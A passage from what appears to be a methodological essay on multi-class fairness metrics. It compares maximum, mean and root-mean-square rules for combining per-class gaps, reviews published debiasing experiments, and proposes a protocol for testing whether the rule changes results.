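| 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The maximum curve bends gently at 0.20 and at 0.10, where further classes reach the limit, and its slope rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and then to 0.16. The mean curve has one sharp bend, at 0.075, where all the gaps that can be closed with little loss of accuracy are closed and the slope jumps from 0.08 to 0.40. Developers often look for such a bend because accuracy falls quickly beyond it. Here they would choose a classifier with no gap in three classes and the original gap of 0.30 in the fourth.

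A developer can also train under one rule and score the result under the other:

| Rule used in training | Accuracy lost to bring the largest gap to 0.10 | Accuracy lost to bring the mean gap to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Mean | 2.8 points | 0.6 points |

Training under the mean rule brings the largest gap down to 0.10 only after it has eliminated the other three gaps. Training under the maximum rule brings the mean to 0.10 at nearly four times the necessary loss. A good method's curve can therefore look poor if its models are trained under one rule and scored under another.

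The size of the difference depends on which gap lowers accuracy most when the lender reduces it. If it were one of the gaps of 0.10, and reducing the others lowered accuracy much less, a tolerance of 0.10 would lower accuracy by 0.6 points under either rule. Both rules require the lender to remove a total of 0.30, and it could take all of that from the other gaps.

Neither the maximum rule nor the mean rule always loses less accuracy. Using the same tolerance for both favours the mean, because its scores start lower, so a more even comparison cuts each score to half its starting value. In this example, halving the maximum loses 1.6 points of accuracy and halving the mean loses 0.7. The result is reversed for the noise-free lender from the first section, whose gaps were 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Halving its maximum loses 3.75 points and halving its mean loses 5. This lender's curve is straight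 under the mean rule but bends at 0.05 under the maximum rule.

### What the published experiments measured

Four studies of multi-class methods show what evidence is available so far:

| Study | Data | Classes | Groups | How the method or score combines classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alghamdi and colleagues | Brazilian exam results | 5 | 2 or 5 | Score takes the maximum |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exam results, US incomes, photos of faces | 4 or 5, and up to 16 in one test | 2 to 8 | Training limits every gap separately |
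| Boubekraoui and colleagues | Seven datasets, including wine quality and law-school admissions | 3 to 5 or 6 | 2 | Score takes the maximum |
| Han and colleagues | Online biographies | 28 | 4 | Score takes the root-mean-square |

Each study's main results use a single rule for combining classes, so they can't show directly how another rule would have changed them. Monnier and colleagues found reversals when they combined groups, so it is plausible that the choice of rule matters for classes too.

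Even when a study uses the maximum, the plotted score can differ from the quantity the method limits. Alghamdi and colleagues limit ratios for every class and group. Their main score averages the gap in recall and the gap in false-positive rates for each class and pair of groups, then takes the largest result. To extend other methods to several classes, they suggest a penalty that adds up the gaps. A method with that penalty would be trained to reduce the sum of the gaps but scored on a maximum.

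Boubekraoui and colleagues' printed formulas subtract one group's rate from the other's in each class, pick the largest signed difference, and only then take its absolute value, which is not quite a maximum rule. Suppose the privileged group's recall is lower in all three classes, by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The largest of the signed differences (−0.05, −0.10 and −0.30) is −0.05, so the score is 0.05 instead of 0.30. If the code follows the formulas, it can report the smallest gap instead of the largest. Taking absolute values before the maximum fixes this.

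### How much accuracy the methods lost

Alghamdi and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 students, dividing the humanities exam score into five bands. Their logistic regression model predicted the right band for 33.6% of students, compared with 20% for random guessing. They report that their method lowered the fairness scores substantially, for example from 0.22 to 0.14, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They also tried adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second model trained to predict each person's group. This also lost little accuracy but reduced the gaps less.

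These curves may look flat partly because the model had little accuracy to lose. With five classes, predicting the most common class for everyone is correct for at least 20% of people and leaves no gaps. The best classifier with no gaps is therefore at most 13.6 points less accurate than this model. Denis and colleagues also found that the method seemed to fail when they required exact fairness, so its curve may not reach zero gaps, where all the rules agree.

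Alghamdi and colleagues' two-class results are more impressive. On a survey of US high-school students, their method cut the score from 0.17 to 0.04 with the smallest loss of accuracy among the methods they compared. But these results don't show how the class rule affects the trade-off. With two classes, a group's false-positive rate for one class is 1 minus its recall for the other, so the score is the same for both classes and the maximum equals the mean.

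Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for both versions of their method at a very strict demographic-parity tolerance of 0.001. The table shows the randomized classifiers, averaged over three runs:

| Data | Classes | Accuracy and score, during training | Accuracy and score, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census (Adult) | 2 | 82.8%, 0.005 | 83.2%, 0.005 |
| Brazilian exam results | 5 | 29.6%, 0.019 | 27.5%, 0.006 |
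| US incomes | 5 | 47.0%, 0.026 | 44.3%, 0.055 |
| Photos of faces | 4 | 71.5%, 0.016 | 73.8%, 0.017 |

Every score exceeds the tolerance by a factor of about 5 to 55. At such strict limits, the curves for different rules should almost meet, and any remaining difference would probably be smaller than the methods' error. On the income data, the version that acts during training is more accurate and fairer, but on the photos it is 2.3 points less accurate at nearly the same score. Using both versions in sequence generally gave results between the two.

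The experiment also suggests that requiring randomized classifiers makes little difference in practice. Using deterministic versions instead changed accuracy by 0.9 points on one set of results for the photos and by less than 0.2 points elsewhere. The deterministic versions had slightly higher scores in most cases. The largest increase was from 0.019 to 0.029, on the exam data.

Accuracy on the Adult data sometimes rose when Zhang and colleagues imposed equalized odds, so the original model must have been below the true fairness–accuracy curve. Any difference between published curves for two rules could therefore come partly from the training method rather than the rule.

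Boubekraoui and colleagues measured performance with the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. This score combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. They trained three versions of their method, one for demographic parity, one for equalized odds and one for both, and tested them with ten-fold cross-validation. At least one version dominated ordinary logistic regression in 19 of the 21 combinations of dataset and fairness score (90.5%). The figure for a typical version is probably lower, because a combination counted if any of the three dominated.

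### More classes and larger losses

Zhang and colleagues also combined attributes of the face photos to make problems with more classes and groups, using an equalized-odds tolerance of 0.05:

| Classes and groups | Original accuracy and score | During training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 classes, 2 groups | 75.8%, 0.146 | 75.2%, 0.059 | 75.2%, 0.056 |
| 8 classes, 4 groups | 63.5%, 0.437 | 58.5%, 0.091 | 60.9%, 0.083 |
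| 16 classes, 8 groups | 56.3%, 0.714 | 48.9%, 0.348 | 46.4%, 0.260 |

The loss of accuracy grew from about half a point to between 7 and 10 points, and the scores still ended further from the tolerance. However, the number of groups grew along with the number of classes, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the losses. The number of rates to compare rose from 32 to 2,048. If the reported score is a maximum, like the limits in training, it would tend to rise with more gaps even if the typical gap stayed the same. A mean might have made the three problems look more alike.

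Small cells probably added to the increase. The test set has about 80,000 photos, an average of 625 for each combination of true class and group in the largest problem, but rare combinations of attributes have far fewer.

Boubekraoui and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their method lowered the F1 score mainly on the crime dataset and, to a lesser extent, on the obesity dataset, the two with the most classes. (The paper lists six classes for the crime data but gives shares for only five.) Both datasets also have fewer than 2,000 cases, so a test fold has only 150 to 200. The losses could come from the number of classes, the small samples or both.

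Four of the seven datasets have three classes, and all seven have two groups. Rescoring those four for demographic parity with the mean would not change any ranking if the maximum uses absolute gaps. Only the wine, obesity and crime data could show an effect of the rule under demographic parity.

### Rankings of debiasing methods

Han and colleagues compared four methods for reducing bias in a model that predicts a person's profession from a biography. They defined four groups by gender and by whether the person comes from a wealthy country. INLP repeatedly removes information about the group from the numerical representation of the text. The other three methods, ADV, DADV and A-ADV, are variants of adversarial training.

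Each method has a setting that trades accuracy against fairness, so the researchers had to select one model per method before comparing them. They tried seven ways of selecting it on development data. They then measured each model's distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness on the test data, with both expressed as percentages and 100 as the best value. Lower distances are better:

| How they selected the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
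|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness at least 5 points better | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness at least 10 points better | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within 5 points of the original accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
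| Highest fairness within 10 points of the original accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method ranks first at least once, even though the fairness rule is always the root-mean-square, so model selection alone can reverse a ranking. A study that compares class rules therefore has to keep the selection method fixed, or it may mistake an effect of selection for an effect of the rule.

Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. In the first row, A-ADV is one point ahead of DADV, but their fairness figures have standard deviations of 7.7 and 6.8 points, respectively.

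Another weakness of the distance is that it depends on the scale of the fairness score. In the first row, A-ADV has an accuracy of 69.7 and a fairness of 78.8, while INLP has 81.4 and 62.4. If a different rule halved every model's shortfall in fairness, the distances would become 32.1 for A-ADV and 26.4 for INLP, and INLP would rank ahead instead. The mean and the sum differ only in scale, so this measure could rank methods differently under those two rules even though their curves are the same. Han and colleagues recommend normalizing the axes when their scales differ.

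Boubekraoui and colleagues' overall trade-off score has the same problem. It is a weighted average of the F1 score and 1 minus the average of three fairness scores. Switching to the mean would shrink the fairness scores and make the F1 score matter more when comparing methods.

Han and colleagues' other proposal, the area under the whole trade-off curve, avoids both problems. It doesn't require selecting a model, and rescaling the fairness axis multiplies every difference between methods by the same factor. DADV scores highest on this measure at 44.5, followed by A-ADV at 44.0, ADV at 43.6 and INLP at 39.8.

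The fairest INLP model is at the zero-gap end of the curve, with a test accuracy of 29.8% and a fairness of 100. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so the model probably labels nearly everyone a professor. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no gaps on any data, but this model's fairness on the smaller development set is only 86.6. The lower figure may come from how the code treats cells with few or no people.

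It would be hard to rescore these models with the maximum because some cells contain very few people. Only 221 training biographies describe rappers, and about 1% of those are of women from less wealthy countries. The test set is smaller than the training set, so it probably contains about one such person. The maximum also can't be calculated from the published root-mean-square, because with 28 classes the largest class value can be anywhere from 1 to 5.3 times the root-mean-square.

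In Boubekraoui and colleagues' comparison, the ranking of methods also depended on the underlying model. With logistic regression, at least one version of their method dominated DEMV, which adjusts the training data, in two thirds of cases. DEMV did best with random forests, while their method did best with XGBoost, which is also based on decision trees. Putzel and Lee's correction had a worse overall trade-off than untreated logistic regression.

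### A protocol for testing the rule

A direct test has to show whether the choice of rule changes how existing models are judged, which only requires rescoring them. It also has to show whether the choice changes the accuracy a developer can reach, which requires training new models under each rule.

The Brazilian exam data would suit both purposes. The outcome is an exam score, so a researcher can divide the same students into three, five or ten bands. This changes the number of classes but keeps the people and groups the same, unlike the experiment with face photos. Under demographic parity with two groups, the rule can't matter when there are three bands, so that version is a control. Any difference between the rules in the control shows how much error the procedure itself produces.

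The full dataset has about 1.4 million students. With 30% of them in the test set, five equally common bands and two groups of equal size, each cell would contain about 42,000 people. A recall gap would have a standard error of about 0.003, compared with 0.017 for the sample of 50,000. The real groups and bands may be less even in size, so the researcher should check the size of the smallest cell before starting.

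The test then has six steps:

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Choose the fairness criterion, the groups, the order in which to combine groups and classes, and the smallest difference that would matter, such as one percentage point of accuracy.
2. **Save the class gaps.** For each model, store a confusion matrix of counts for every group. Han and colleagues recommend publishing these matrices because other researchers can calculate many different metrics from them. Their biography data would need 4 × 28², or 3,136, numbers per model.
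3. **Rescore every model.** Calculate the maximum, the mean and the root-mean-square from the same matrices. Record which models are on the frontier under each rule and how the methods rank. The sum needs no separate ranking.
4. **Retrain under each rule.** Use the same data, base model and number of tolerances. Set the tolerances at equal shares of the original model's score, for instance 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, because the same number means different things under different rules.
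5. **Score each new model under every rule.** This shows how much accuracy a developer loses by training under one rule when an auditor will use another.
6. **Repeat the process** with other random seeds and other splits of the data.

The researcher should select models on validation data and plot their results on separate test data. Otherwise, the frontier will include models that scored well only by chance.

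The theory gives two checks on the results. At any tolerance t, the accuracy under the maximum should lie between the accuracies under the mean at t/K and at t. Models trained under one rule should also do at least as well on that rule as models trained under another rule. If the results clearly violate either check, the training method hasn't found the best classifiers, and the researcher should fix that before interpreting any difference between the curves.

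To compare the curves, the researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the two rules at matching tolerances. Testing both models on the same people removes much of the noise from this difference, because an unusually difficult test set lowers both models' accuracy. The researcher can compute the interval by bootstrapping the difference. Intervals based only on repeated splits are often too narrow, because the splits share many of the same people. The bootstrap doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so the researcher should report that variation as well.

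The researcher needs a separate test for rankings, because two rankings can differ by chance even under the same rule. One way is to randomly divide the test set in half many times and rank the methods in each half under both the maximum and the mean. For each division, the researcher can measure how well the rankings from the two halves agree when both use the same rule, and how well they agree when one uses the maximum and the other the mean. If agreement between the rules is no worse than agreement within either rule, there is no evidence that the rule changes the ranking. If it is clearly worse, the researcher can use the saved class gaps to find which outcomes are responsible.
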